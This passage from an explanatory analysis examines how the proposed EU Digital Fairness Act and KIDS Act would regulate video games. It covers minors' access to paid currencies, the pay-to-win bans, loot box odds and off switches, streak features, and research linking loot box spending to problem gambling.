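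Publishers will care even more about whether adults could still buy packs in a game that counts as directed at minors. Petrov assumes that the ban would cover the whole game, but Article 15 of the leaked draft, as quoted by Mobilegamer.biz, provided only that companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors". If the final wording is similar, a publisher that can tell adults from minors could argue that it may still sell packs to adults. The Scottish Games Network's impossible choice would then have a third option, which is to keep the game open to everyone but sell card packs only to players the publisher knows are adults.

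### Three games

The audience shares in these three cases are invented. Minors make up 5% of players in the puzzle game, which advertises to adults, and 30% in the football game.

| Game | If any label below 18 is enough | If the label is only one piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PEGI 3 puzzle game | Directed at minors | Probably not directed at minors; stricter rules only for known minors |
| PEGI 16 football game with card packs | Directed at minors | Probably directed at minors |
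| PEGI 18 shooter with a known 15-year-old player | Not directed at minors; stricter rules for the 15-year-old | The same |

The dispute matters most for the puzzle game. Suppose its studio sells extra moves to commuters, most of them over 40, and has never asked players their age. On the strict reading, the studio would have to stop selling extra moves, at least until players showed they were adults, and 95% of the people affected would be adults. If the label is only one piece of evidence, the studio could carry on as before, except with players it knows to be minors. It could no longer do so if it released a new version with cartoon kittens and advertised it on children's video channels, even though the label would still be a 3.

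The football game probably meets the audience trigger either way, and its label matters little. The birth dates in its accounts would show that almost a third of its players are minors, which is above even the leaked draft's threshold. A publisher could contest those figures, but it would struggle to argue that it didn't intend to have teenagers in its game.

The 15-year-old in the shooter, who gave a true birth date, couldn't buy loot boxes or paid advantages, and the paid currency would stay disabled unless a parent approved it. Nothing would change for the other players. If the same teenager used an older brother's account, the publisher wouldn't know a minor was playing and, on Petrov's wording, would have no special duty. The PEGI 18 label might also count for less if the publisher paid streamers with mostly teenage audiences to promote the game, because marketing also counts as evidence.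 The blog reports that Article 11 would separately ban influencers from presenting products as suitable for minors when they aren't.

### What the KIDS Act would add

The DFA would define when a company has to treat a player as a minor, but not how the company should check the player's age. According to the blog, the proposal leaves age checks to the EU KIDS Act, a separate children's online safety law that the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. CERRE had recommended that the DFA refer to the existing DSA guidelines on the subject instead.

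*EU Kids Act* (Steininger, 2026) reports that the KIDS Act would cover online games as well as social media and would place the burden of proof for child protection on providers. The act also names PEGI as a benchmark, so Steininger thinks the consequences for the games industry may be limited. A publisher could therefore rely on its PEGI label under the KIDS Act and find the same label used against it under the Digital Fairness Act. *Game and USK Warn Against Weakening of Youth Protection* (Steininger, 2026) reports that the German trade association game and the rating body USK fear the KIDS Act could weaken the protection of minors.

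A Commission document leaked before the KIDS Act proposal made app stores, not games, responsible for checking age, according to GRYOnline.pl's *Unia Europejska bierze się za gry sieciowe żerujące na naiwności dzieci*. If the final law does the same, it could greatly widen the DFA's knowledge trigger. On its own, the trigger mostly covers minors who give their real birth date or whose parents have set up a child account. If stores told publishers whether each player was a minor, publishers would have reasonable certainty about nearly everyone with an account of their own. The clause about extra personal data would then hardly matter, because publishers would receive the information without asking for it. But the KIDS Act is also only a proposal, and Parliament and the Council could adopt either law without the other.

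### The same bans for 6- and 17-year-olds

The German association game objects that the DFA would set the same bans for 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds, which its press release says would upend established systems of youth protection. Age ratings have several steps because children change a lot between those ages. A 6-year-old may not understand that a purchase costs real money, while a 17-year-old may have a job and a bank card. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), Video Games Europe and the EGDF say that PEGI ratings, parental controls and spending tools already protect players, and that the DFA would undermine these protections.

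One reply to this objection is that a single limit at 18 is common in law. German contract law itself puts everyone from 7 to 17 in one group, who generally need a parent's consent to spend more than their pocket money. The proposal also leaves some room for age, because parents could approve a paid currency for a 17-year-old but keep it switched off for a six-year-old. Petrov mentions parental approval only for paid currency, while Mobilegamer.biz extends it to pay-to-progress purchases. Neither mentions it for loot boxes, so the objection is strongest there, especially for players aged 16 and 17, whom PEGI considers old enough for games with paid random items.

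Parliament could respond by letting parents approve loot box purchases by minors aged 16 and over. This would bring the law closer to PEGI's criteria and make the circular problem with the card packs much less serious. It would also make checking ages harder, because a company would have to tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds as well as minors from adults, and would need more exact information about every teenager.

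### Whether the rules lead to more age checks

By contrast, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues that rules for minors alone will make age checks necessary in more places (Stroebele Romero, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, 2026). If a practice harms people of all ages, she would ban it for everyone, and she would add special protection for children only where they really need it. BEUC had also asked for bans on paid loot boxes and pay-to-win in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), without suggesting an age limit.

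The proposal wouldn't oblige companies to process extra data, but a company that doesn't have to check ages may still want to. The football publisher could lose all its card pack sales to adults unless it can show which players are adults, so an age check might pay for itself within days. Suppose the game has ten million players, of whom three million are minors. To keep selling to adults, the publisher would ask all ten million for proof of age, including seven million adults whom the ban isn't meant to protect.

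Leaving age checks to app stores would reduce the problem. A store could check each customer once and tell studios only whether the person was a minor, so dozens of studios wouldn't each hold a copy of the customer's identity card. This probably wouldn't satisfy EDRi, since adults would still have to prove their age to the store before buying a card pack.

A ban for all ages would need no age checks, but it would take loot boxes away from adults who enjoy them. Stroebele Romero reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave a similar reason for not banning addictive features such as daily streaks for adults, saying that they can harm adults too but that many adults like them. A ban only for minors, however, requires someone to determine which players are adults, and the DFA leaves open who would do this.

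## Currencies switched off and paid advantages banned for minors

Under the stricter rules, parents would decide whether a minor can use paid in-game currency, but they probably couldn't allow pay-to-win or pay-to-progress purchases. For example, a mother could let her son buy gems but couldn't let him spend them on a more powerful sword.

### How a parent would switch the currency on

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary, Article 14 requires virtual currencies to be "disabled by default for minors" until a parent approves them. Published accounts don't explain how a parent would give approval or how a studio would check that it came from a parent.

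Consoles and app stores already have parental controls that could help apply these restrictions. On an iPhone, parents can turn on Ask to Buy, which sends a child's purchase requests to the parent's phone. Google Play has a similar function. PlayStation lets parents cap a child's monthly spending, and Nintendo lets them block purchases in its online shop. An adult normally has to set up the family account first, which is some evidence that whoever approves a purchase is responsible for the child.

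These tools control payments, while Article 14 is about in-game currency. An app store handles the €5 payment for 500 gems but normally plays no part when the player spends them on a costume. To rely on the store's tools, a studio would need the store to confirm that a parent had approved gems in that game. A studio that also sells gems on its own website would need a separate approval system there.

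It would also have to verify who is a parent. In its November 2025 resolution, Parliament called for an EU age-verification app and use of the European Digital Identity wallet, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Proof of age would stop a 14-year-old from approving gems for herself, but it would not stop her 18-year-old brother from approving them for her.

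How long an approval lasts matters at least as much. If a teenager buys 30 packs a year, a parent who has to approve each one gets 30 chances to refuse, while a parent who approves the currency once may forget about it within a few purchases. The consumer organisation BEUC went further in *Children protection online in the EU* (2025), asking companies to restrict minors' payments by default and to reapply the restriction "after each session".

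BEUC's demand covered payments in general, whereas the default in Article 14 covers only in-game currency. A studio could presumably sell a 14-year-old a costume directly for €6, and the article wouldn't require a parent's approval. Store controls would still apply if the parent had set them up. Some studios might respond by giving minors a shop with prices only in euros, which would make prices clearer but wouldn't limit spending.

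### Coins that a minor already has

Petrov relays a question from the trade site GamesIndustry.biz about whether disabling a currency only stops a minor from buying more coins or also blocks the existing balance. Suppose a 14-year-old has 900 coins when the rule takes effect, having bought 500 and earned 400 by playing. If the rule stops only new purchases, she can spend all 900. If it blocks the whole currency, she can't spend any of them, including the 400 she earned, until a parent approves.

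Summaries of the proposal suggest that minors would be blocked from spending in-game currency as well as buying it. "Disabled" would be an odd word for a currency that still works in the shop, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the "use" of virtual coins by minors would be off by default, though a newspaper summary is weak evidence on such a fine point. The Scottish Games Network provides stronger support, saying that the proposal treats every exchange of in-game currency as a formal purchase. If so, spending old coins counts as a purchase, and even a rule that stopped only purchases would block it.

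The main objection to freezing a balance is that the family has already paid for it. If no parent ever approves the currency, the studio keeps the money and the player gets nothing. Even if the 14-day right of withdrawal covers in-game currency, it wouldn't help with most old balances. Freezing earned currency is even harder to justify, because the game would be giving minors rewards they couldn't use. A studio could avoid this by creating a separate currency for rewards, but the consumer authorities advise against mixing several currencies.

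A rule that let minors spend any balance could also be avoided with gift cards. Shops sell currency for some games on these cards, which a teenager can buy with cash and redeem later. If redeeming a card doesn't count as a purchase, minors could keep adding new currency and spending it. Parliament and the Council could deal with both problems by letting minors spend earned coins and any coins bought before the rule applies, while blocking all other coins until a parent approves.

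### What makes an advantage or an obstacle unlawful

Article 16 of the leaked draft banned companies from offering minors "pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms", according to Mobilegamer.biz. Accounts of the published text differ in a detail that could decide many cases. Petrov reports a ban on both kinds of purchase, "including paid ways past artificial difficulty walls", while the Scottish Games Network describes a ban on mechanics that confer "unfair competitive advantages" or bypass artificial difficulty.

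If artificial difficulty is only an example, as in Petrov's version, the ban could cover any purchase that speeds up a minor's progress, including a paid skip past a boss that the studio made hard because players enjoy hard bosses. If the difficulty has to be artificial, the studio could sell that skip, and an authority that objected would have to show that the boss was artificially hard. The word "unfair" could narrow the pay-to-win ban in a similar way. A studio would argue that selling a strong weapon isn't unfair if other players can earn the same weapon in 40 hours.

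"Artificial" difficulty presumably means an obstacle that exists mainly so that the studio can sell a way past it, since all difficulty in games is designed. The Scottish Games Network accepts that the practice exists, and blames a handful of aggressive operators for "manufacturing artificial friction".

An authority could look for such obstacles in a game's data. Suppose players of a puzzle game average two attempts at each of the first 29 levels and 15 at level 30, where the game first offers extra moves for 90 gems. If level 31 takes two attempts again, the studio will struggle to explain the jump as a normal increase in difficulty. It would have a much better defence if the levels became steadily harder, or if level 30 were just as hard in a version without a shop. Internal tests of which difficulty sells the most extra moves would be the strongest evidence, but only the studio has them.

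It is also unclear whether parents could lift the ban. Mobilegamer.biz reported on 11 November that pay-to-progress mechanics would be prohibited for minors "unless a parent approves". A day earlier, however, it had described a flat ban in the leaked draft, and Petrov mentions approval only for currency. A flat ban is therefore more likely. It would also be simpler to apply. If parents could approve only pay-to-progress purchases, studios would have to decide whether a stronger sword counted as one, even though it can help a player both defeat other players and get past a difficult monster.

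Under a flat ban, parents could buy a 16-year-old a €70 game but couldn't approve a €1 energy refill in it. BEUC justifies its own call for a ban by describing paid loot boxes and pay-to-win together as "a gateway from gaming to gambling". This argument is more convincing for loot boxes than for the refill, which involves no chance. The better argument against the refill is that the studio creates the shortage and then charges the child to end it.

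### Which purchases the ban would catch

Published accounts don't list the banned products. The answers below follow from the reported wording, and several could change depending on how the final text defines its terms.

| Purchase | Caught by the ban? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Costume | No | The costume also helps in play, for example as camouflage |
| Stronger weapon | Yes, if players compete | In a solo game, it would have to count as pay-to-progress |
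| Energy refill | Probably | A court decides that a wait isn't artificial difficulty |
| Skipping a timer | Probably | The same |
| Battle pass | Doubtful | Depends on the rewards and on whether players can buy steps |
| Expansion with new levels | Probably not | The expansion includes equipment for use against other players |

Energy systems and timers are doubtful cases because waiting isn't difficult in the usual sense. A skilled player can't make an eight-hour building timer run faster. A studio could reasonably defend the wait as a break for players, but that defence is much weaker if the studio also sells a way to skip it.

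Whether a battle pass gives a paid advantage may depend on the individual reward. If 48 of its 50 rewards are costumes and two make the player's character advance faster, an authority could object to those two, and the studio could replace them for minors. Some games also let players buy the steps of a pass instead of earning them. A minor who does this is paying to progress, even if all the rewards are cosmetic.

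An expansion shows most clearly why the ban needs a definition. A player who has finished level 30 can't reach level 31 without buying the expansion, so the player literally pays to progress. But the expansion adds more game to play, whereas a timer skip removes a delay from a game the player already has. The Commission almost certainly didn't mean to stop a 17-year-old from buying new levels, and a sentence in the recitals could rule out that reading. The Scottish Games Network reported a warning from trade bodies that the ban could cover almost any standard in-app purchase. That warning is exaggerated for costumes but reasonable for battle passes.

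### A 14-year-old's session before and after the rules

Suppose a 14-year-old plays a free castle game and has given her real birth date, so the studio knows she is a minor. The shop sells gems only in packs of 500 for €5, and she has 100 left from an earlier pack. Suppose also that refills and timer skips count as pay-to-progress and that parents can't lift the ban.

| Moment in the game | Today | New rules, gems off | New rules, parent approves gems |
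|---|---|---|---|
| Her energy runs out after 20 minutes | Buys a refill for 50 gems | Waits | Waits |
| A tower needs eight hours to build | Skips the wait for 50 gems | Waits | Waits |
| She loses to a player with a better bow | Pays €10 for two packs and buys the bow for 600 gems | Can't buy the bow | Can't buy the bow |
| She sees a costume for 300 gems | Buys it | Can't buy it | Pays €5 for one pack and buys the costume |
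| End of the session | €10 spent, 100 gems left | Nothing spent, 100 gems left but perhaps frozen | €5 spent, 300 gems left |

Today, 700 of the 1,000 gems she spends go on items the ban would remove from her shop even if her parents approved of them, so their decision would affect only the costume.

The new rules wouldn't necessarily make the game more pleasant for her. Her energy would still run out after 20 minutes, and she would have no way to continue. She might do something else, which her parents may prefer, or open another game. If all the players were minors, the studio would have little reason to keep an energy limit that earned it nothing. But if adults still pay for refills, the studio has a strong reason to keep the limit and might not remove it just for her.

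### Games that adults and teenagers play together

Adults could still buy advantages such as a better bow, so minors could still lose to players who had paid. Today a 14-year-old can catch up by paying €10. Under the ban she would have to earn the bow by playing, if the game allowed that. Petrov reports that the trade site Game Developer found a related gap in the text, which doesn't cover games that teenagers share with adults and in which players must buy something to advance.

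A studio could stop selling advantages altogether, which would be fairest to players and probably the most expensive option for the studio. It could instead match minors only with other minors, which works much better in games with many players. Suppose 200 people, 60 of them minors, are waiting for five-against-five matches, and the game sorts them by skill into ten equal groups. Each group of 20 can fill two matches. If the studio also separates players by age, an average group has 14 adults and six minors, so ten adults can play while four adults and all six minors wait. A parent and child who play on the same team would also need an exception.

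Giving minors the bow for free would keep everybody in the same matches, but adults would then have a reason to register as 14-year-olds. It would be safer to let players own different bows but make all bows equally strong in matches between players. The bow would then be worth less to paying adults, and the studio would lose some income.

The currency rule also creates a problem for adults in mixed-age games. If a game counts as directed at minors and the studio switches its currency off for every account, adults would have to prove their age to turn it back on, since asking them for a parent's permission wouldn't make sense.

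Adults would get no new protection from opponents who pay. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission asked in its consultation whether all consumers should be able to turn off pay-to-progress and pay-to-win mechanisms, but published accounts of the proposal don't mention such an option for adults. Even if adults could turn off pay-to-win purchases, they would still meet opponents who had made them, unless the studio also changed how it matched players.

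Some studios may prefer to apply the same rules to everyone rather than run separate versions. Petrov cites Game Developer's view that publishers might not maintain a separate EU version, so changes made for European teenagers could also affect players elsewhere.

### Whether existing parental controls are enough

In a joint statement reported by Mobilegamer.biz, Video Games Europe and the EGDF count parental controls and spending tools among the "protections that already work". The Scottish Games Network supports part of this claim, saying the industry has worked with platform holders to build spending and playtime controls into consoles, PCs and mobile devices.

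This shows that controls are available, but not how many parents use them or how much they reduce unwanted spending. The passages Mobilegamer.biz quotes from the statement contain no figures on either. Platform companies could supply much of the missing evidence, because they can count child accounts with spending limits and purchases that parents refuse. They would have more trouble counting minors who play on adult accounts, for whom the controls matter most.

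According to Servant Volquin, 78% of participants in the Commission's consultation wanted addictive in-game features off by default for minors, with parents able to turn them back on. The question didn't specify which features, and the result doesn't measure what parents do at home.

Consumer authorities see parental controls as useful but not sufficient. Servant Volquin notes that the CPC Network's principles encourage effective, age-appropriate controls, including on the platform that distributes the game. Under the principles, studios should also avoid business models that rely on excessive spending by vulnerable players. The Commission's 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act already cover tools for guardians, virtual currencies and in-app purchases (European Commission, 2026). But they apply to online platforms, so a game without platform features may fall outside them.

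Article 14 differs from existing controls mainly in its default. Many of today's tools have no effect until a parent sets them up, whereas Article 14 would keep the currency off until a parent acted. According to The Brussels Times, Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt says the proposal's off switches for addictive features place all the responsibility on the user. Her criticism doesn't apply to the currency rule for minors, because that protection would be on by default.

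A protective default helps only if the game can identify the player as a minor, often because a parent has already set up a child account. Suppose 100 players aged 14 use a game made for adults. Forty have child accounts on which their parents already approve every purchase, 30 gave their real birth date but have no parental controls, and 30 gave a false one. The default would apply to the first 70, but it would make a big difference only to the 30 of them without parental controls. The 30 who gave false birth dates could keep buying coins.

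Approval could also become a formality. A parent whose child asks for gems in the middle of a match may approve them to end the conversation, especially if the request doesn't show what the gems can buy. The parent would have a real choice if the request showed the price of a typical item and how much the child had spent that month, and let the parent set a limit. Many stores and consoles already have tools they could use to build such a request, but the published accounts of Article 14 mention only the approval.

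## Paid random rewards and switches to turn features off

A player who wants a particular item from a loot box can't know in advance what it will cost, even if the box has a clear price. Article 15 of the proposal would require games to show the odds and let players turn off paid random rewards, and it would ban selling those rewards to minors. Article 17 would add a separate switch for features that encourage compulsive play, including free ones.

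### What counts as a paid random reward

In *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, Evans (2026) reports that the proposal defines "variable reward systems" as virtual items offering random rewards. Petrov gives loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs as examples. The definition seems to require that the player pays, the product is virtual, and chance decides what the player gets. A packet of paper football stickers would not qualify because it isn't virtual, although its buyers also don't know what they will get.

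Loot boxes and card packs bought with money or paid currency meet all three. So do gacha draws, named after Japanese machines that sell toys in capsules, in which a player pays for a random character or weapon from a large pool. A prize wheel meets them only when the player pays for the spin, as with an extra spin for €1 but not a free daily one.

Free boxes with paid keys are a harder case. If a shooter hands out locked crates after matches and sells keys for €2, the player pays €2 and receives a random item, just as if the crate itself had cost €2. The publisher could argue that the crate is free and that the key is not random, because it always opens a crate. But the word "systems" supports treating crate and key as one product. Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines the new duties, would also make it risky to separate the crate from the key just to avoid the rules.

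A shop could also show what is in a box before the player pays, but reveal the next box only after the player buys this one. No single purchase would then involve chance. A player hoping for a rare sword would still pay €2 for an unwanted hat to see the next box. A narrow definition of paid random rewards could miss this design, although it affects players much like an ordinary loot box does.

| Product | Covered by Article 15? | Reason or doubt |
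|---|---|---|
| Loot box, card pack or gacha draw bought with money or paid currency | Yes | Meets all three conditions |
| Free crate with a paid key | Probably | Depends on treating crate and key as one system |
| Box that shows its contents before purchase | Doubtful | Chance decides only what the shop offers next |
| Free daily spin of a prize wheel | Probably not | Nobody pays, though Article 17 might apply |
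| Random treasure from monsters in a €70 game | Almost certainly not | The player pays for the game, not for each draw |

In some games, such as *EA Sports FC*, players can get packs with either earned or paid currency. The wording that Mobilegamer.biz quoted from the leaked draft leaves unclear whether minors could still open these packs with earned currency. If "paid-for" describes the individual transaction, a 15-year-old could keep opening packs with coins she had earned in matches. If it describes the whole system, the publisher would have to remove those packs from her game too. Under the first reading, she couldn't spend money on packs, but she could get used to opening them every day until she turns 18 and can pay for them.

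### What the odds tell a buyer

If a draw costs c and gives a chance p of the item a player wants, the item costs c / p on average. At €2 a draw and a 1% chance, that is €200. The probability of having the item after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives these results for players who keep drawing until they succeed:

| Draws | Money spent | Players who have the item by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €20 | 10% |
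| 69 | €138 | 50% |
| 100 | €200 | 63% |
| 230 | €460 | 90% |
| 459 | €918 | 99% |

Half of the players pay €138 or less, but the average is €200 because a few unlucky players pay far more. About 37% still lack the item after 100 draws, which may surprise anyone who expects a 1% chance to guarantee one success per hundred draws. Failed draws don't improve the odds, so a player who has spent €200 without success can still expect to spend another €200 on average.

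The odds are therefore useful only together with the price. If a draw costs 200 gems, the player would learn under Article 14 that 200 gems are worth €2, and under Article 15 that the chance is 1%. The player would still have to divide €2 by 1% to get the average cost of €200. None of the published accounts mentions a duty to show this figure, although a studio could calculate it automatically and "€200 on average" would be much harder to overlook than "1%".

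Sources differ on what the odds would refer to. Petrov writes that games would have to show which types of item a system can contain and the odds for each type. Mobilegamer.biz reported that the leaked draft required the odds of getting each item. The site later found that the published proposal "largely matches" the leak, but that description is too general to settle the difference.

The difference can be expensive for players. In a football game, for example, a pack might cost €2 and have a 5% chance of containing one of 50 "legendary" cards. If a buyer wants one famous striker and all 50 cards are equally likely, the chance of getting him is 0.1% per pack and the average cost is €2,000. If the studio makes the striker ten times rarer, the average cost rises to €20,000. Odds by type would be 5% in both cases, so the buyer could calculate only that getting any legendary card costs €40 on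 average.

A studio can publish accurate odds for every item and still leave most buyers underestimating the cost of a full set. If a box contains one of ten equally likely costumes and each draw costs €2, a particular costume takes ten draws on average, or €20. The full set takes about 29 draws, or €59, because players increasingly get costumes they already own. The last missing costume alone costs €20 on average.

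A law would also have to specify whether the odds are per card or per pack. If a pack contains five cards and each has a 1% chance of being a particular striker, the pack has about a 4.9% chance of containing him. Both figures are correct, but buyers need the odds per pack because they pay by the pack.

### Guaranteed drops

Many games with random draws have what players call a "pity" system, which guarantees the item after a fixed number of failures. With a 1% chance, €2 draws and a guarantee on the 100th draw, nobody pays more than €200 for the item. The average falls to about €127 because the guarantee cuts off long unlucky runs. About 37% of players still reach the 100th draw and pay the full €200.

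Published accounts of Article 15 don't mention guarantees, and a duty to show odds is hard to apply to them. For example, a prize might have a 1% chance on each of the first 99 draws and be guaranteed on the 100th. Averaged over all players' draws, the chance is about 1.6%. Displaying 1% without the guarantee would make the system look worse than it is, but displaying 1.6% would overstate the chance for a player who buys only a few draws. The clearest disclosure would give the basic chance, the draw on which the guarantee applies, and how many draws the player has left before it.

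The last number also helps sell draws. A player who has failed 80 times has spent €160, and the item will now cost at most another €40. Buying 20 more draws may make sense for someone who wants the item, even if paying €200 at the start would not have. If the count resets when a seasonal event ends, a player who stops also loses the progress from those 80 draws. Players need to know about the reset before their first draw, when they can still decide not to start. Even if Article 15 doesn't require this disclosure, an authority could argue that leaving it out is a misleading omission under the general rules.

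### A switch for the whole system

Petrov describes the off switch for random rewards as a simple way to turn off "the whole system", so a player wouldn't have to reject each type of pack separately. It's unclear from the accounts whether the game would then remove the packs from the shop or leave them on display and block the payment. Removing them would be much more helpful to somebody trying not to buy any.

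How quickly a player can reverse the choice matters at least as much. Someone who turns off card packs may be trying to stop themselves from buying one after losing a match. If one tap brings the packs back, the switch delays that purchase by only a few seconds. Gambling operators address the same problem through self-exclusion, which normally lasts for a minimum period even if the customer has a change of mind. Nobody has reported a minimum period in Article 15. Without one, players would have to rely on studios to offer it voluntarily.

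The proposal limits how a studio could try to get players to turn paid random rewards back on. It blacklists ten manipulative designs, which Domínguez de Olazábal says include making refusal complicated and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. A game that asked at every login whether the player wanted card packs again would probably break the rule against repeated attempts. Hiding the off switch five menus deep would be hard to defend under Article 29.

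In a football game where the best cards come mainly from packs, a player who turns packs off could also end up with a weaker squad than opponents who keep them on. The published accounts mention no duty to sell the same cards directly or to offer another way of earning them. Turning off paid boxes is a much easier choice in a game where they contain only costumes.

Evans also writes that the proposal would require "spending limits" on loot boxes. No other account mentions them, and the phrase may be a loose description of the off switch. A real limit would restrict even players who never changed their settings, whereas the switch protects only those who use it. A cap of €50 a month, for example, would allow 25 draws at €2 each, giving a player a 22% chance of getting the 1% item in any month.

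### Streaks, reminders and reasons to come back

In the leaked draft, Article 17 covers features that encourage "compulsive or excessive use". Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Petrov adds notifications that the player didn't trigger. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* had treated both random rewards and streaks as addictive design. The Commission puts them in separate articles, so a free prize wheel that falls outside Article 15 might still need an off switch under Article 17.

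A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used a game and usually rewards longer runs. REVERA describes a version in which a player who misses one day loses six days of progress. By the seventh day, the player may open the game mainly to protect what the earlier visits earned. The studio can then profit directly from the fear of losing a streak by selling a way to repair a broken one.

Most of the effect on spending is less direct. If a streak gets players to visit more often, income can rise even though few visits lead to a purchase. Suppose one visit in 100 leads to a €2 purchase. A player who visits ten times a month spends 20 cents on average, and one who visits 25 times spends 50 cents. If a streak causes that increase among a million players, monthly income rises from €200,000 to €500,000 without any change to the shop. The true gain would probably be smaller, because someone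 who logs in just to keep a streak alive may be less inclined to buy.

Notifications work well with the energy systems described earlier. REVERA's example is the message "Your energy is full!", which brings the player back when playing is free again. Twenty minutes later, the energy runs out and the game offers a refill. Under the proposal, an authority wouldn't have to connect the message to a particular refill. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 3(3) treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that EU consumer law protects.

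Whether the switch would cover the message about full energy depends on whose account is right. Stroebele Romero describes the notifications as misleading, which would exclude this message because it is true. Petrov's wording would cover it, because the player didn't ask for it. Petrov's version makes more sense, since the blacklist already bans fake notifications and there would be little point in offering players a switch for something unlawful. The rule presumably wouldn't cover a reminder that the player had set for a finished tower. An invitation from a friend is harder to classify, because a person triggered it, but not the player who receives it.

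According to Stroebele Romero, the KIDS Act would ban features such as streaks for children altogether, which helps explain why some accounts describe the Article 17 switch as a right for adults. If Parliament and the Council adopted the DFA without the KIDS Act, and the switch were only for adults, minors would have less control over streaks than adults.

### How the Commission could extend the list

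The Commission could add features to the list in Article 17, such as timers that tempt players to return every eight hours. It would do this through delegated acts, which let it change details of a law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council could block such an act but couldn't rewrite it. The Scottish Games Network includes this power among the design rules that concern the industry, and studios that plan updates years ahead have reason to worry that the list could grow.

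The Commission could add a feature to the list in Article 17, which would let players turn it off, or to the blacklist under Article 10, which would ban it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal dispute over the blacklist, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and a new ban may well count as essential. A new off switch is less drastic and should be easier to defend.

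Sibony and colleagues welcome the updating powers but think them too narrow because they cover only digital practices. They say the powers are in Articles 10 and 17, which suggests that the Commission couldn't use them to widen Article 15's definition. If studios invented a new kind of paid random reward, such as the box that reveals its contents one purchase at a time, courts would have to decide whether the existing definition covered it.

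### Whether features should start on or off

The switch in Article 17 leaves these features on until a player turns them off. Stroebele Romero reports that Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic MEP, wants them off by default and says shifting the responsibility onto users isn't enough. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but Domínguez de Olazábal reports that its impact assessment rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

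There is good evidence that default settings matter. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Many kept the default contribution and the default fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Pensions differ greatly from daily streaks, and the study doesn't show how many players would use an Article 17 switch. But if people leave a setting alone when their retirement income depends on it, few will probably search a game's menus to turn off a feature that affects how they spend their evenings.

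Virkkunen defends the choice by saying that some people like streaks because they help them exercise or learn a language. She says the option to turn such features off must be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, fears the result will be another "stupid cookie banner" that makes users accept or reject a list of features whenever they open a website or app. She says technology companies asked for exactly this opt-out model.

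The comparison with cookie banners only partly supports her side. EU law generally requires consent before a website may place tracking cookies, so tracking is supposed to be off by default, and companies show banners to get users to turn it on. Games would have the same reason to ask if streaks were off by default, but a switch in the settings for turning them off would need no banner. Companies can, however, strongly influence how users answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues, found in a small field experiment that removing the reject button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

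In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adult players, 600 enjoy a streak, 300 don't care and 100 play more than they want to because of it. If only 5% of each group ever change a setting, leaving the streak on by default means that 95 of the 100 still play more than they want to. Turning it off by default means that 570 of the 600 lose something they like. Fewer players lose out under the Commission's approach, but missing a streak is a small loss compared with the serious harm that compulsive play can cause.

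The 5% figure is also unlikely to hold both for turning a streak on and for turning it off, because a studio has much more reason to tell players about a streak they could turn on than about one they could turn off. Most of the 600 would soon hear about the feature, so a default of off would harm them much less than the example suggests. This is the best argument for Barley's position, provided that the ban on repeated requests stops the studio from wearing down the other players until they turn the streak on too.

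Public support for that position is hard to measure. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. Support among all respondents was probably lower, because the figure excludes those who opposed EU action, and they would be unlikely to favour a stricter version of it.

The case for leaving adults the choice is stronger for paid random rewards than for streaks. Even players who never change a setting must decide to buy each card pack, and many adults spend no more on packs than they can afford. The off switch works least well for the people who most need it, because those who have already lost control of their spending have to decide to stop and stick to that decision.

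Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies accused of manipulation could use the existence of a switch as a defence. Some features listed in Article 17 might break the general ban on unfair practices even if players could turn them off. A streak that threatens to wipe out a year's progress at midnight and then offers to save it for €5 would be a strong candidate. She therefore wants the relationship between Article 17 and the general ban clarified.

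## Research on loot boxes, children's spending and earlier bans

Loot boxes are the only kind of purchase that the proposal would both ban for minors and let all players switch off, presumably because they resemble gambling. Psychologists have studied whether loot box buyers have gambling problems or develop them later. Several countries already have rules on loot boxes, and researchers have checked how well companies follow them.

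### The link with problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that damages a person's finances, relationships or health. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that ask, for example, whether people bet more than they can afford to lose. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) reports that a 2021 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.26 between problem gambling scores and spending on loot boxes. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so problem gambling statistically accounts for only about 7% of the variation in loot box spending.

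In money, the difference between the groups can still be large. The 1,172 players surveyed for *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019) reported what they had spent on loot boxes in the past month:

| Group | Players | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| No gambling problem | 596 | $11.14 |
| Low risk | 313 | $21.87 |
| Moderate risk | 56 | $27.55 |
| Problem gamblers | 207 | $38.24 |

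Problem gamblers made up 18% of this sample and accounted for about 35% of the spending. Their share of the sample is far higher than in the general population, so the survey doesn't show how common they are among players. The highest spender reported $2,300, a tenth of the sample's total. A few people who spend this much can raise a group's average a lot.

The link between loot box spending and problem gambling may be stronger among teenagers. In *Adolescents and loot boxes*, a survey of 1,155 players aged 16 to 18, the correlation was 0.35, which corresponds to 12% of the variation. The figure in the 2019 survey was 5%, although the two studies used different statistical tests. *The role of microtransactions in Internet Gaming Disorder and Gambling Disorder*, a systematic review, compares groups of gamblers in three studies. In each, people without gambling problems spent the least on loot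 boxes.

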